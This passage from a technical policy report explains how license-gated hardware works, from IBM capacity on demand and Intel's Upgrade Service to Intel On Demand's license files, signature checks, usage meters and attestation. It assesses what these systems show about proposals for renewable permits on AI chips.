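# Intel On Demand, Nvidia vGPU licensing and the case for licensed AI compute

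## What license-gated hardware is, and why it bears on AI

License-gated hardware ships with working capabilities that the buyer can use fully only after supplying a valid license from the vendor. IBM has sold servers this way for decades, and Intel has tried it twice on its own processors. People who work on AI policy have become interested in the practice because some of them want AI chips that would run only with a current permit.

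Intel's fourth-generation Xeon, a server processor codenamed Sapphire Rapids, is an example of license-gated hardware. Besides its general-purpose cores, it has several accelerators, circuits that each do one kind of job faster than the cores can. One of them, QuickAssist, compresses and encrypts data. On selected models, Intel shipped QuickAssist complete but switched off. To use it, the owner had to buy a license, a small, digitally signed file made for that one processor. Installing the file turned the accelerator on without anyone having to open the machine.

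Intel first called this program Software Defined Silicon and later renamed it Intel On Demand. Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* lists the other locked features, including a unit that speeds up the movement of data in memory, another for analytics, and SGX, which isolates a protected region of memory for sensitive code. A buyer could license each feature separately or pay more upfront for a processor with everything enabled. Intel has since abandoned the program.

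### Why vendors sell this way

Designing a processor costs a great deal, but adding a circuit to each copy costs little, so manufacturers have a reason to make one design and charge customers different prices for it. Suppose one customer would pay $3,000 for a processor because it has a lot of traffic to encrypt, and another would pay only $2,000 because it has none. At a single price of $3,000, the vendor makes one sale, and at $2,000 it makes two and collects $4,000. If it sells the processor for $2,000 and the encryption license for $1,000, the first customer buys both, the second buys only the processor, and the vendor collects $5,000.

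Gating also lets the vendor and its resellers stock fewer models, since a license can turn one model into another after the sale. The vendor can also earn money from machines it sold years ago. Killian reports that Intel pitched a benefit to customers too, arguing that businesses could move spending from capital budgets to operating budgets.

The reasoning is a little different for very large machines. IT Jungle's *IBM Discounts Let CPUs And Memory Go Mobile For Less* (2015) explains that a big IBM system costs so much that hardly anyone could buy one with all its capacity active. Inactive capacity lets a customer start small. The article also says that IBM and its rivals have another motive, which is to keep capacity scarce and profitable.

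License gating differs from binning, the much older practice of sorting chips at the factory. Some chips come off the line with a faulty core or patch of memory, so the manufacturer permanently disables the bad part and sells the chip as a cheaper model. Guru3D, reposting an Engadget story from 2010, observed that chip companies have a simpler excuse for locked parts in that case. Manufacturers sometimes disable working circuits too when they need more of the cheaper model, so the excuse doesn't always hold. Either way, the owner of a binned chip can't buy the disabled part later, whereas a license-gated feature has to work when the chip ships because the vendor hopes to sell it.

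### The parts of a licensing system

Customers would have no reason to pay for a license if they could write their own, so vendors sign each license digitally. A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The vendor keeps the private signing key *s* secret and puts the public key *p* in every device. To issue a license, the vendor writes a message *m* ("turn on QuickAssist in processor 1234") and computes a signature, σ = Sign(*s*, *m*). The device then computes Verify(*p*, *m*, σ), which returns "valid" only if someone holding *s* signed exactly that message. Reading *p* out of the chip doesn't help a forger, because nobody knows a practical way to compute *s* from *p*.

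The processor number in the message matters as much as the signature, because without it one paid license would unlock every chip of the same model. So each device needs a unique number that its owner can't change, and the check has to compare that number with the one in the license.

The public key *p* doesn't have to be secret, but it must be protected against replacement. An owner who could swap it for a key of their own could sign their own licenses. Designers therefore store the key, or a fingerprint of it, where it can't be changed, such as in read-only circuitry or microscopic fuses that the factory can blow only once. Engineers call such a component a root of trust because every later check relies on it and no lower-level component can check it.

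The license check can run in the chip's own circuitry and firmware, or in ordinary software on the host computer. Firmware is the low-level software that a manufacturer stores in a device and that runs beneath the operating system. Intel On Demand ran the check in the chip and its firmware. For its virtual GPUs, or vGPUs, Nvidia runs the check in the driver, the program through which an operating system controls a device. A vGPU is all or part of a physical graphics processor, assigned to a virtual machine. Where the check runs matters for security because whoever administers a computer usually controls its operating system and drivers, but has much less control over what happens inside the processor.

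The device also needs non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off, so that it doesn't lose its license at every restart. If the license has a time limit, this memory must also be protected. Otherwise, an owner could copy its contents on the first day of a 30-day license and restore them each time the license is about to expire.

Finally, the designer has to decide what happens when the device finds no license. An unlicensed Intel feature stays off, while an unlicensed Nvidia vGPU starts at full capability and loses performance later. A vendor mostly has to consider how much inconvenience paying customers will tolerate when something breaks. In a permit system for AI chips, this choice would determine whether a failed license server idles a data center and whether a smuggled chip keeps working.

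Many systems add attestation, which reverses the direction of signing. The device uses its own private key to sign a statement about its identity and state, such as which firmware it is running. An outsider with the matching public key can check the statement without visiting the machine. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of Google, which uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. A vendor can sell a one-time unlock without attestation, but billing for use or showing a regulator what a chip has been doing is much harder without it.

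### IBM's capacity on demand

IBM sells dormant processors and memory under the name capacity on demand. In its simplest form, the purchase is permanent. IBM (2004) described the procedure for its iSeries, a line of midrange business servers. The customer ordered an activation at the current list price, and IBM generated a code, which it mailed out and posted online. The code was unique to the target server, so the license was already bound to one device.

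Temporary capacity needs more bookkeeping. IBM installed a record on its mainframes that specified which resources the customer could switch on, how much of each, how often, for how long, and whether for a test or for real work. Some of these records held prepaid tokens, which the system deducted as the customer used capacity. IBM's *System z Capacity on Demand* (2012) explains that for specialty processors, the system deducted one token for each processor active at the peak of a 24-hour window, so a customer whose use peaked at five spent five tokens that day. General capacity was counted in a finer unit, the MSU, IBM's measure of mainframe processing power. An extra 86 MSUs for 300 days required 86 × 300 = 25,800 tokens.

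IBM's *Elastic Capacity on Demand* describes an enablement code that lets a customer turn on processors and memory by the processor-day or gigabyte-day, while the system monitors how much is active and for how long. On the z16 mainframe, IBM offers records that can raise a backup site to the main site's production level for up to a year.

The business has lasted, and IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025) covers the z17, its current mainframe generation. So customers will accept locked hardware for a very long time under the right conditions, and IBM's conditions are favorable. Its buyers are few and deal continually with IBM or its partners. The lock lets them add computing power for a busy week without a hardware delivery, which they would otherwise struggle to arrange. They also have little reason to attack the mechanism, because a bank that cheated on its mainframe tokens would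 be cheating a supplier it can't easily replace.

### The Intel Upgrade Service

Intel took the idea to ordinary shoppers in September 2010 with a $50 card that unlocked features on a single cheap desktop processor, the Pentium G6951. Hollister (2010), in *Intel wants to charge $50 to unlock stuff*, reported that a reader had spotted one at Best Buy, an American electronics chain. The buyer ran an installer, typed in the code from the card and restarted the computer. The processor then had an extra megabyte of cache (fast memory on the chip) and Hyper-Threading, which lets one core work on two streams of instructions at once. According to The Register's *Intel trials downloadable CPU upgrades* (2010), Intel offered the chip to a limited number of system builders, including Acer's Gateway brand, in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Spain.

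In 2011 Intel extended the service to newer processors, and there the upgrade mostly raised clock speed. WikiChip's *Upgrade Service* lists six models in all:

| Sold as | Became | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium G6951 | Pentium G6952 | Hyper-Threading on; cache from 3 to 4 MB |
| Core i3-2312M | Core i3-2393M | 2.1 to 2.5 GHz; cache from 3 to 4 MB |
| Core i3-2332M | Core i3-2394M | 2.2 to 2.6 GHz; cache from 3 to 4 MB |
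| Core i3-2102 | Core i3-2153 | 3.1 to 3.6 GHz |
| Pentium G622 | Pentium G693 | 2.6 to 3.2 GHz |
| Pentium G632 | Pentium G694 | 2.7 to 3.3 GHz |

The upgraded speeds deserve some caution, because Vättö (2011), in *Intel to Offer CPU Upgrades via Software for Selected Models*, worked out the same figures for three of these chips from the performance gains that Intel advertised.

Press accounts also disagree about which processors the service covered. Killian identifies the 2010 chip as the G6950, and TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* describes the whole service as covering one model. Intel's product listing includes a Pentium G6951 with 3 MB of cache at 2.80 GHz, which matches the 2010 reports, and CRN's *Intel Adds Core i3, Pentium Processors To Upgrade Service Program* gives the same model number for the 2010 pilot. The service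 began with that one model but had expanded by 2011, when derGoldstein's *Intel To Offer CPU Upgrades Via Software* (2011) quoted a passage from Intel's upgrade page naming the i3-2312M, the i3-2102 and the Pentium G622.

The lock was fairly loose by later standards. WikiChip reports that Intel's activation server validated the code and that the upgrade belonged to the motherboard, where the machine probably stored it, not the processor. An owner who replaced the motherboard lost the upgrade, and an owner whose hardware failed had to ask Intel for a new code.

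Critics immediately objected on principle. The writer Cory Doctorow called the idea "fundamentally anti-private-property" and argued that it turned owners into tenants (quoted in Burt, *Intel to Pilot Chip Upgrade Program*, 2010). He also wondered whether Intel would sue someone who worked out how to unlock the chip without paying. Intel replied that the card saved people from buying a new computer or taking the old one to a shop. Associated Press' *Intel's test* (2010) pointed out that PC makers, who also bought from Intel, might not like a supplier helping their customers put off the next purchase.

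Price was a good part of the trouble. PC Perspective, which WikiChip cites, noted that a buyer could have had a better processor, a Core i3, for about $15 more than the Pentium, without buying a card. Vättö calculated that a $50 upgrade to the Pentium G622, which cost about $65, would have meant paying 77% more for at most 23% more speed. It is uncertain whether the 2011 cards did cost $50. Engadget's *Binning* page gives that price, but Intel's spokesperson told CRN that resellers now set their own. Because customers were offered locked hardware at a bad price, it's hard to tell how much they disliked the locking itself.

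Resellers were also split. One system builder told CRN that the scheme could bring in new revenue, while another couldn't imagine presenting it to a customer as a benefit. Intel called the pilot's reception "generally positive" and its running cost negligible. The service expanded in 2011, which suggests that the bad press alone didn't end it. It ended in 2013 according to WikiChip, or in 2011 according to some other histories.

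### From product licenses to permits for AI chips

Governments that restrict the export of AI chips lose most of their leverage once a chip has left the country. They would keep some of it if each chip needed an operating license, a renewable, chip-specific permit without which the chip would stop or slow down. CNAS proposes these licenses as a way to enforce export controls and perhaps, later, international agreements about AI. It also points out that some companies already use hardware licenses of this kind commercially.

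Intel On Demand and Nvidia's vGPU licensing matter to the case for licensed AI compute because the parts that switch on an accelerator or limit a virtual GPU might also be able to make the use of an AI chip depend on a permit. The mechanisms are clearly similar, since a permit system would need the same identities, keys, checks and protected memory. But On Demand controlled optional features, and a Xeon with no license still worked as a server. A permit would control the AI chip's main function, and the owner would have to keep renewing the permit.

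Licensed AI chips would also have to withstand more motivated attackers. IBM and Intel could assume that most customers wouldn't attack their own equipment over a license fee. A smuggler with a warehouse of restricted AI chips has far more to gain, as well as physical possession of the hardware and plenty of time. CNAS itself warns that vendors don't typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with that much access and time. How far the commercial systems count as evidence for AI permits depends on what they checked, where the check ran, and what happened when it failed.

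## How Intel On Demand activated a processor feature

Intel launched its fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processors, the first that On Demand covered, on January 10, 2023, as The Stack reported. On Demand also covered the fifth generation, codenamed Emerald Rapids. Customers could pay once to activate a feature or pay based on usage.

### What Intel sold

Intel made the fourth-generation chips in two designs. The larger has four tiles, separate pieces of silicon in one package, and each tile has one accelerator of each kind. The smaller is a single piece of silicon with fewer accelerators. ServeTheHome's *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward* counted 24 launch models of the larger design and 28 of the smaller, and worked out how many came with no working unit of each accelerator:

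| Accelerator | What it does | Units on larger design | Units on smaller design | Launch models with none working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickAssist (QAT) | Compresses and encrypts data | 4 | 2 | 56% |
| Dynamic Load Balancer (DLB) | Spreads network processing across the cores as the load changes | 4 | 2 | 56% |
| Data Streaming Accelerator (DSA) | Moves and transforms data between memory, storage and network devices | 4 | 1 | 0% |
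| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator (IAA) | Speeds up database and analytics queries | 4 | 1 | 60% |

Every model had at least one working DSA, but only 58% of the larger chips had all four working, so Intel was shipping a lot of unused silicon.

According to Intel, the larger and smaller fifth-generation designs had the same maximum number of each accelerator. Intel also sold some small fourth-generation chips under the fifth-generation name. These chips had at most one DSA and one IAA. They had no QuickAssist or DLB, so a license could not add either.

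Intel licensed two features besides the accelerators. The first was a higher limit on the size of enclaves, the memory regions that SGX protects. Cheaper models had a lower limit, which a license raised to 512 GB. Only 37% of the launch models had the 512 GB limit from the start. The second, which Intel added on fifth-generation chips, was VROC (Virtual RAID on CPU). It lets the processor manage several drives as a group so that data can survive the failure of one. Intel listed three versions of VROC and offered the most limited one, which only keeps duplicate copies, solely through On Demand.

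Sellers bundled the accelerators into suites. Supermicro's *Intel Built-In Accelerators* lists a Communication/Storage Suite 2, which activated two QuickAssist units and two DLBs, and a Suite 4, which activated four of each plus four DSAs. Analytics Suite 1 activated one IAA, and Analytics Suite 4 activated four IAAs and four DSAs. The smaller suites match what the smaller chip design physically contains.

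Intel had considered licensing much more than this. The patent application *Software Defined Silicon Feature Licensing* (Bartfai-Walcott, Baldwin and colleagues, 2021) describes an eight-core processor that ships with two cores active. The customer later licenses two more cores, and then the remaining four. The application also describes licensing the clock speed. Intel's lists of On Demand features don't include cores, clock speed or AMX, the part of the Xeon that speeds up the matrix arithmetic used in AI.

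Customers bought licenses mainly from companies that sell or rent out servers. The first of these companies were H3C, Inspur, Lenovo, Supermicro and Variscale. A later version of Intel's product page lists Supermicro, Variscale and Montage Technology for one-time activation, HPE and phoenixNAP for usage-based payment, and Lenovo for both.

Intel doesn't seem to have published any prices. It told ServeTheHome only that pricing would vary between one-time and periodic fees, and TechRadar's *Intel officially launches its pay-as-you-go CPU platform* reported that Intel had yet to announce any. Supermicro mentions an additional cost, and Lenovo's *Intel On Demand Communications & Storage Suite 4* lists that suite as an ordinary part for several of its servers, but neither gives a figure. This makes it hard to judge whether On Demand was as poor a bargain as Intel's $50 upgrade card.

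### From the order to a working feature

Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024), a manual for its server customers, explains how a buyer activated a feature. If the customer ordered the license together with the server, the factory installed it and the feature worked on delivery. A customer who ordered the license after buying the server received an authorization code by email, which proved the purchase but couldn't unlock the feature by itself.

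The customer then had to look up the processor's Protected Processor Inventory Number (PPIN), a 64-bit number that identifies a single processor. On a Lenovo server, the customer could read it through the management controller, a small separate computer on the main board that administrators use to manage the machine remotely. The customer entered the PPIN on Lenovo's licensing website, along with the authorization code and the server's type and serial number. The website generated a file called an activation key, which the customer downloaded and installed through the management controller or with a command-line tool. Finally, the customer cut the server's power and restored it.

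Lenovo required every processor in a server to have the same On Demand features. Since each license names a single PPIN, the owner of a two-processor server needed two licenses.

The technical documentation in Intel (2022) describes how activation worked inside the machine. Intel archived this public repository in November 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The processor has to receive an Authentication Key Certificate (AKC), a key record it uses to check later activation files, and a Capability Activation Payload (CAP), a signed file that specifies which feature to activate on one particular processor.

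On Linux, the owner delivers the AKC and the CAP through a driver that was added to the kernel, the core of the operating system, in version 5.18. The driver provides a directory for each processor, containing several special files (Linux kernel, 2022). Writing to `provision_akc` sends an AKC to the processor, and writing to `provision_cap` sends a CAP. Reading `state_certificate` returns a record of the licenses that the processor holds. Administrators can use Intel's command-line tool, *sdsi* (2022), instead of handling these files directly.

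An activation goes through these steps:

1. The driver copies the AKC into a mailbox, a 1,024-byte area through which software and the On Demand hardware exchange data. It adds a command number and sets a flag to start the transfer.
2. The On Demand firmware processes the AKC and writes it to the processor's non-volatile memory. It then clears the flag and leaves a status code for success, timeout or failure. Software can also check a separate bit that shows whether the processor has a license key.
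3. The driver sends the CAP through the same mailbox with a different command number.
4. The On Demand hardware checks the CAP using the AKC it already has. If the check succeeds, the processor's configuration changes.
5. The owner performs a cold reboot, which means turning the power off completely, and the feature becomes fully active.

Intel doesn't explain why an ordinary restart isn't enough, but it calls the feature codes in a license "fuse bundles". Chip factories traditionally disable features by blowing fuses, so the name suggests that a licensed processor reads its stored settings at power-on much as it reads its factory fuses.

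The driver only carries the files, so an administrator who controls Linux can submit any file but can't make the processor accept it. The management controller can also use the mailbox, so the owner of a Lenovo server didn't have to go through the operating system. On some processors, the startup firmware can block the operating system from using the mailbox, leaving the management controller as the only route.

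None of these steps requires the server to be online. The file has to come from the seller, but someone could download it on another computer and carry it to the server on a memory stick. Proposals for offline licensing of AI chips also depend on this, since a data center may not want to connect its chips to an outside license server.

Lenovo's manual describes the customer installing a single activation key and doesn't mention a separate AKC. Lenovo may have written the AKC at the factory, or the activation key may have contained both parts, but neither Intel nor Lenovo has publicly explained which.

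After the restart, the owner could export a state report and upload it to Lenovo. The report contains the PPIN, the state certificate, a timestamp and a count of pending activations. Lenovo made the upload optional, but a vendor has good reason to want it. Bartfai-Walcott and colleagues worry about a customer who obtains a license, gets a refund for it as unused, and then installs it. The report helps to catch this by showing what is on the processor, if the vendor can trust it.

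### The license file, field by field

Intel documents the layout of a license as the processor stores it and returns it in the state certificate. To make this concrete, suppose that a processor has the invented PPIN 0A1B2C3D4E5F6071 and that its owner buys a one-time license for a feature with the invented code XY01. The license would look like this:

| Field | Size in bytes | Value in the example |
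|---|---|---|
| License type | 4 | 1, for a one-time upgrade (2 would mean metered) |
| License ID | 8 | 0000000000004C21 |
| PPIN | 8 | 0A1B2C3D4E5F6071 |
| Reserved | 8 | Empty |
| License revision | 4 | 1 |
| Number of feature codes | 4 | 1 |
| Feature code | 4 | XY01 |
| Reserved space for that feature | 28 | Empty |

The fields before the feature code take up 36 bytes and each feature adds 32, so a license for *n* features takes up 36 + 32*n* bytes, or 68 bytes in the example. These sizes don't include the signature, and Intel hasn't published the full layout that a CAP has before the processor accepts it.

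The license type specifies whether the customer has bought the feature outright or pays by use, in which case the processor also meters usage. The license ID is a unique 64-bit number that Intel uses to track the license. Intel notes that a license could move from one processor to another. The PPIN ties the file to a single chip.

A feature code is four characters long. Intel gives CC02 as an example, but its repository has no list matching codes to features. An outsider who read a processor's state certificate could therefore see that the processor held a license but could not look up what the license activated. It is also unclear whether a suite such as Communications & Storage Suite 2 had one code or several.

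The firmware ignores the contents of the reserved space after each feature code, but the signature covers them. A seller could therefore put a note there, such as an order number, and the owner couldn't change it without invalidating the signature. Intel could also have given the space a function in later firmware.

The patent application describes a license with a start window, a number of hours within which the customer has to use it, but the published format has no field for this window or for any date. As far as the layout shows, a one-time license was good indefinitely. An operating license for an AI chip would need a way for the chip to detect that the license has expired, which Intel's file lacked.

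Before the licenses themselves, the state certificate gives the number of licenses, which Intel says always goes up, and the size of each one, with a bit that marks whether the license is valid. It also contains a fingerprint of the key that the processor uses to check signatures.

### Who signs what

Intel's documentation describes the fingerprint as a 384-bit hash of the original equipment manufacturer's (OEM's) ECDSA384 key. The OEM here is a server maker such as Lenovo. ECDSA is a widely used digital signature method, and 384 refers to the size of the numbers it works with. A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value, and with a good one nobody can find a second key that produces the same value.

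The equipment maker's full public key seems to come with each CAP, so the processor needs to store only the key's hash. This saves some memory, because the hash takes up 48 bytes and a public key of this type takes up 96.

Intel hasn't published the exact procedure for the check, but the stored data imply something like the following. Let *h* be the stored hash, *p* the public key that comes with the CAP, *m* the license and σ the signature. The processor should accept the license only if

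Hash(*p*) = *h*,

Verify(*p*, *m*, σ) = valid, and

the PPIN in *m* = the processor's own PPIN.

The first condition prevents owners from using their own key, and the other two prevent them from using an altered license or a genuine license made for another processor.

On this reading, individual licenses are signed with the server maker's key rather than a single Intel key, which limits the damage if a key is stolen. Someone who stole Lenovo's signing key could write licenses for processors that hold the hash of Lenovo's key, but those licenses would fail on a processor set up for Supermicro.

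It is less clear who signs the AKC, which puts the hash there. The processor counts failed AKC authentications, so it must already contain something to check the AKC against. This is probably an Intel key built in at the factory. If so, Intel would decide which companies can issue licenses for a processor, and the chosen company's key would sign each license. Intel's public documentation doesn't confirm this, but it's hard to see how the system could be secure if anyone else made that decision.

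It is unclear from the public documents how much independence the server makers had. Even if a key nominally belonged to Lenovo, Intel's computers could have held it and signed the licenses. Intel told ServeTheHome that it ran On Demand jointly with the hardware providers, and that the system included an interface for ordering licenses. Lenovo's website may have used this interface to request every license from Intel, which could then have refused any of them. Lenovo may equally have signed licenses on its own servers and paid Intel afterward.

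The patent application shows that Intel had at least thought in detail about delegating licensing. In the design by Bartfai-Walcott and colleagues, a company applies to Intel for the right to issue licenses. Intel checks the company's credentials, then sends it two pieces of code. The company uses the first to generate its own unique signature. The second turns the feature on or off in the chip, and Intel encrypts it so that the company can pass it along but not read it. The company can therefore sell the features Intel has packaged for it but can't work out how to unlock others.

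The same patent application describes how Intel could refuse a license because of the feature, the customer or the chip's geographical location. Refusing licenses by location would help a government enforce export controls. The application also describes license servers on a customer's own premises. If one of these servers loses contact with Intel, Intel can restrict it to issuing licenses that make up for failed components. A patent application only shows what a company wanted to protect, and Intel may never have built any of this. However, the stored hash of the equipment maker's key is consistent with the application's description of separate signatures.

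### Limits on attempts and updates

The processor limits the number of attempts to install a license. Software can read these limits from registers, which are small storage locations. One register holds the number of CAPs that have failed authentication since the last power cycle and the threshold for such failures, as well as a separate count and threshold for AKCs. Another shows how many installations the processor allows between power cycles and how many remain.

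Each of these numbers occupies three bits, so none can be higher than 2³ − 1 = 7. Intel hasn't published the thresholds it used, and they may have been lower.

The failure limit is useful mainly against attacks that need many tries, such as disturbing the processor's power supply at the moment of the check in the hope of causing a mistake. It isn't there to stop people from guessing a valid 384-bit ECDSA signature, which would be hopeless even with seven billion attempts.

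Three cases show how the check and the limits work together. They reuse the processor with PPIN 0A1B2C3D4E5F6071 and assume an invented threshold of three failures.

An owner with the right file writes the AKC and then the CAP. The key's hash matches, the signature is valid and the PPIN is correct, so the processor stores the license, and the number of remaining installations goes down. After a cold reboot, the feature works and the license appears in the state certificate.

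**A file for another processor.** The owner tries a license bought for another server, whose processor has the PPIN 0A1B2C3D4E5F6072. The server maker signed this file, so the signature is valid, but the PPIN doesn't match. Lenovo's software displays "Invalid processor PPIN in Activation key". The owner could change the final 2 in the file to a 1 to match, but the signature covers the PPIN and would no longer be valid. Lenovo doesn't say whether its software checks the PPIN first or leaves the check to the processor.

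The owner now submits the edited file several times. Each attempt fails authentication, and the failure count rises from 0 to 3. The processor then presumably accepts no more CAPs, including the correct one, until somebody turns the power off and on. Lenovo lists an error message for a processor that needs a cold reset before the next installation, although it doesn't specify which limit triggers the message. Restarting takes an honest owner who has mixed up some files a few minutes, but an attacker who needs thousands of attempts has to power the server down every few tries.

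Lenovo's software also rejects a license that is already on the processor. Lenovo tells customers with several activation keys to install them in the order they acquired them, but gives no reason. Bartfai-Walcott and colleagues propose storing a license identifier and version number on the chip so that a customer can't save an old license and use it later. Lenovo's rule may have had a similar purpose.

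### What frequent renewal would require

Non-volatile memory also typically wears out after many rewrites, and the processor sets warning flags when its memory reaches 50, 75 and 90 percent of its update limit. Intel hasn't published the limit or said whether a processor that reaches it rejects new licenses or merely becomes unreliable.

The memory can also fill up. Lenovo has an error message for a processor without enough space for another license, and the only remedy listed is to contact support.

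A customer who buys one or two upgrades over the life of a server should have little trouble with any of this. An AI chip that needed a new permit every week would be a different matter. Suppose that a designer reused Intel's mechanism as it stands and installed a new one-feature license at each renewal. The license takes up 68 bytes, and the header needs another 4 to record its size, for a total of 72. If old licenses stay in memory, as the ever-rising license count suggests, five years of renewals would require the following:

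| Renewal period | Updates in five years | Memory for licenses | Power cycles at seven updates each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 60 | 4,320 bytes | About 9 |
| Weekly | 260 | 18,720 bytes | About 37 |
| Daily | 1,825 | 131,400 bytes | About 261 |
| Hourly | 43,800 | 3,153,600 bytes | About 6,257 |

The last column is optimistic, because seven is the highest number the register can hold. If each new license needed a cold reboot to take effect, as an Intel activation did, weekly licenses would require 260 power cycles and daily licenses would require 1,825. Operators of large AI clusters would object strongly, since a training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks and powering them down interrupts the work.

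A chip designer could avoid most of these limits of Intel's design. A renewal that only extends a deadline doesn't have to change the processor's configuration, so it shouldn't need a reboot. The chip could overwrite the previous permit to save space. It could also keep the current permit in ordinary memory and write only a small record to non-volatile memory, enough to stop the owner from reusing an old permit after a restart. But the designer would have to build this in from the start, and Intel's hardware is evidence only for licenses that change rarely.

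For customers who paid by use, the processor could hold one metered license and count how long the feature had been active, so Intel didn't need to issue a new license for every period of use.

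## How Intel On Demand measured use and proved its records

Intel's pay-per-use option, called the consumption model, suited customers who couldn't predict what they would need. Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at Intel, argued in HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) that a buyer may not know at first whether its software will ever use an accelerator. Intel had tried the business model with some customers on the previous two generations of Xeon.

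### Who offered pay-per-use

HPE sold the consumption model through GreenLake, a service that charges companies for the computing capacity they use, including on their own premises. HPE's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise announces breakthrough GreenLake cloud platform innovations* (2021) introduced an earlier version, Silicon on-Demand, in June 2021. Developed with Intel, it let customers activate and pay for extra processor cores and memory without installing new parts. Intel told Blocks & Files, a storage news site, that a 40-core Xeon could technically run with any number of cores from one to 40, although a server maker might not offer every combination.

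Lenovo's equivalent service, TruScale, also offered extra cores in 2021, but it measured use from outside the processor. According to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo TruScale Enables Silicon-as-a-Service by Intel* (2021), Lenovo treated a server's power draw as a proxy for how much the customer used the server, and Intel accepted this. Lenovo could read the power supply without running software on the server. The proxy is rough because graphics cards and drives also draw power. It is unclear whether Lenovo kept this method once Intel's processors had their own meter.

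phoenixNAP rents out whole physical servers, and it added fourth-generation Xeons in April 2023. phoenixNAP's *Bare Metal Cloud* offers them by the hour, or up to 30% cheaper with a monthly or yearly reservation. A customer on these terms pays for time with the server, whether or not it uses an accelerator. Intel's meter may therefore have determined what phoenixNAP owed Intel and never affected the customer's bill, but neither company seems to have published the terms.

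Jim McGregor, an analyst at Tirias Research, told HPCwire that charging by use made sense for cloud companies but was hard to do "at the silicon level". HPCwire also noted that Intel might have no access to a server on a customer's premises. Pay-per-use could work there only if the processor kept a record that Intel could trust from a distance.

### The meter certificate

The processor keeps this record in its non-volatile memory and returns it as a meter certificate. Linux has been able to read the certificate since version 6.2, as Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features* reported. For the invented processor and feature from the license example, Intel's published layout would give something like this:

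| Field | Size in bytes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Block label | 4 | MTDB |
| Version | 4 | 1 |
| PPIN | 8 | 0A1B2C3D4E5F6071 |
| Counting unit | 4 | 1,000 milliseconds |
| Length of the feature data | 4 | 8 |
| Reserved | 8 | Empty |
| Master counter label | 4 | MMRC |
| Master counter | 4 | 2,592,000 |
| Feature code | 4 | XY01 |
| Feature counter | 4 | 648,000 |

The master counter measures how long the processor has had power, and it only goes up. Each metered feature adds a code and a counter, so a certificate covering *n* features is 40 + 8*n* bytes.

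Every counter has 32 bits, so it can count to 4,294,967,295. At the default unit of one second, that is about 136 years. If Intel had set the unit to one millisecond, the master counter would have run out in less than 50 days.

The Intel engineer who maintains the On Demand driver proposed the Linux code for reading the record (Box (2022), in *[PATCH V2 1/9] platform/x86/intel/sdsi*). The tool in that proposal expected the fields in a different order from the one in Intel's documentation and would have mistaken the version number for the counting unit. The layout in a later version of the tool, *intel sdsi*, matches the documentation.

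Box, in *[PATCH V4 4/9] platform/x86/intel/sdsi*, explains that the processor updates the certificate only every eight hours. Intel doesn't say why, but a likely reason is wear on non-volatile memory. Saving the counters every second for five years would take about 158 million writes, while saving them every eight hours takes 5,475. Administrators can also read the current values, but without proof from the processor that they are genuine. Intel doesn't say what happens to time the processor hasn't yet saved when a server loses power.

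### Time enabled or time in use

It is unclear from Intel's public documents whether a feature counter runs whenever the feature is enabled or only while software is using it. The layout refers only to "the feature being counted". Box says the certificate gives access to "the utilization metrics of enabled features", and utilization normally means use.

The design is also some evidence that each feature's counter measures time in use rather than time enabled. A counter of enabled time would rise in step with the master counter while the feature stayed on. The seller could calculate the same number by noting the master counter at activation, so a separate counter for each feature would add little. This is only an inference, and an engineer could have used "utilization" loosely.

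Even time in use needs a definition. Some Xeons have four QuickAssist units, and a single counter might advance at the same rate whether one or all four are busy. Use is harder to define for the license that allows larger SGX enclaves, because that license raises a limit. The counter might run whenever any enclave exists, or only when one exceeds the old limit. Intel doesn't say which features it metered, so it may never have had to define use for SGX.

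### From two readings to a bill

In the example, the master counter reads 2,592,000 seconds, or 30 days of powered-on time, and the feature counter reads 648,000 seconds, or 180 hours. The feature counter has therefore run for 648,000 / 2,592,000 = 25% of the processor's powered-on time. That share covers the processor's whole life, so if a customer activated the feature halfway through, the share since activation would be higher.

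A monthly bill needs two readings. Suppose that the seller reads the meter again 30 days later:

| | First reading | Second reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master counter | 2,592,000 | 4,752,000 | 2,160,000 |
| Feature counter | 648,000 | 1,080,000 | 432,000 |

The customer owes for 432,000 seconds, or 120 hours. At an invented price of $0.50 an hour, the bill is $60. In general, if *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the two feature readings, *u* is the counting unit in milliseconds and *r* is the hourly price,

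bill = *r* × *u* × (*F*₂ − *F*₁) / 3,600,000.

The seller can check the readings against the master counter. It rose by 25 days in a 30-day month, so the server was probably off for five days. The feature counter should never rise by more than the master counter, and neither should fall. The certificate contains no date, so the seller has to record when it took each reading.

Because of the eight-hour updates, a bill could omit up to eight hours of recent use, worth $4 here. The counters are cumulative, so the next bill would include the missing time.

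The providers could have charged differently. For storage on GreenLake, for example, HPE measures use every day and bills for the monthly average. An Intel patent application, *Software defined silicon guardianship*, includes separate procedures for a customer and a manufacturer to start a billing reconciliation, which suggests that Intel expected the two sides to compare records.

### How the processor proved its record

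Despite its name, the meter certificate contains no digital signature. A customer could change 1,080,000 to 700,000 in a copy and send it to the seller, and nothing in the file would reveal the change. The proof comes from a separate exchange that uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for checking one component's identity and state from another. *SPDM Over TCP Binding* (Cabre and Ruan, 2024) calls it the de facto security protocol for embedded modules.

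SPDM calls the component that asks the questions the requester. In Intel's description, the requester is a trusted component of the server, and the On Demand hardware answers through the same mailbox that carries licenses. After a restart, a full exchange goes like this:

1. The requester asks which version of SPDM the hardware supports and what it can do. They agree on algorithms, which for On Demand are SHA-384 for hashes and ECDSA with the P-384 curve for signatures.
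2. The requester asks for the hardware's certificate chain, which contains its public key and signatures vouching for that key. A requester that already has the chain can ask for its hash instead, or skip this step.
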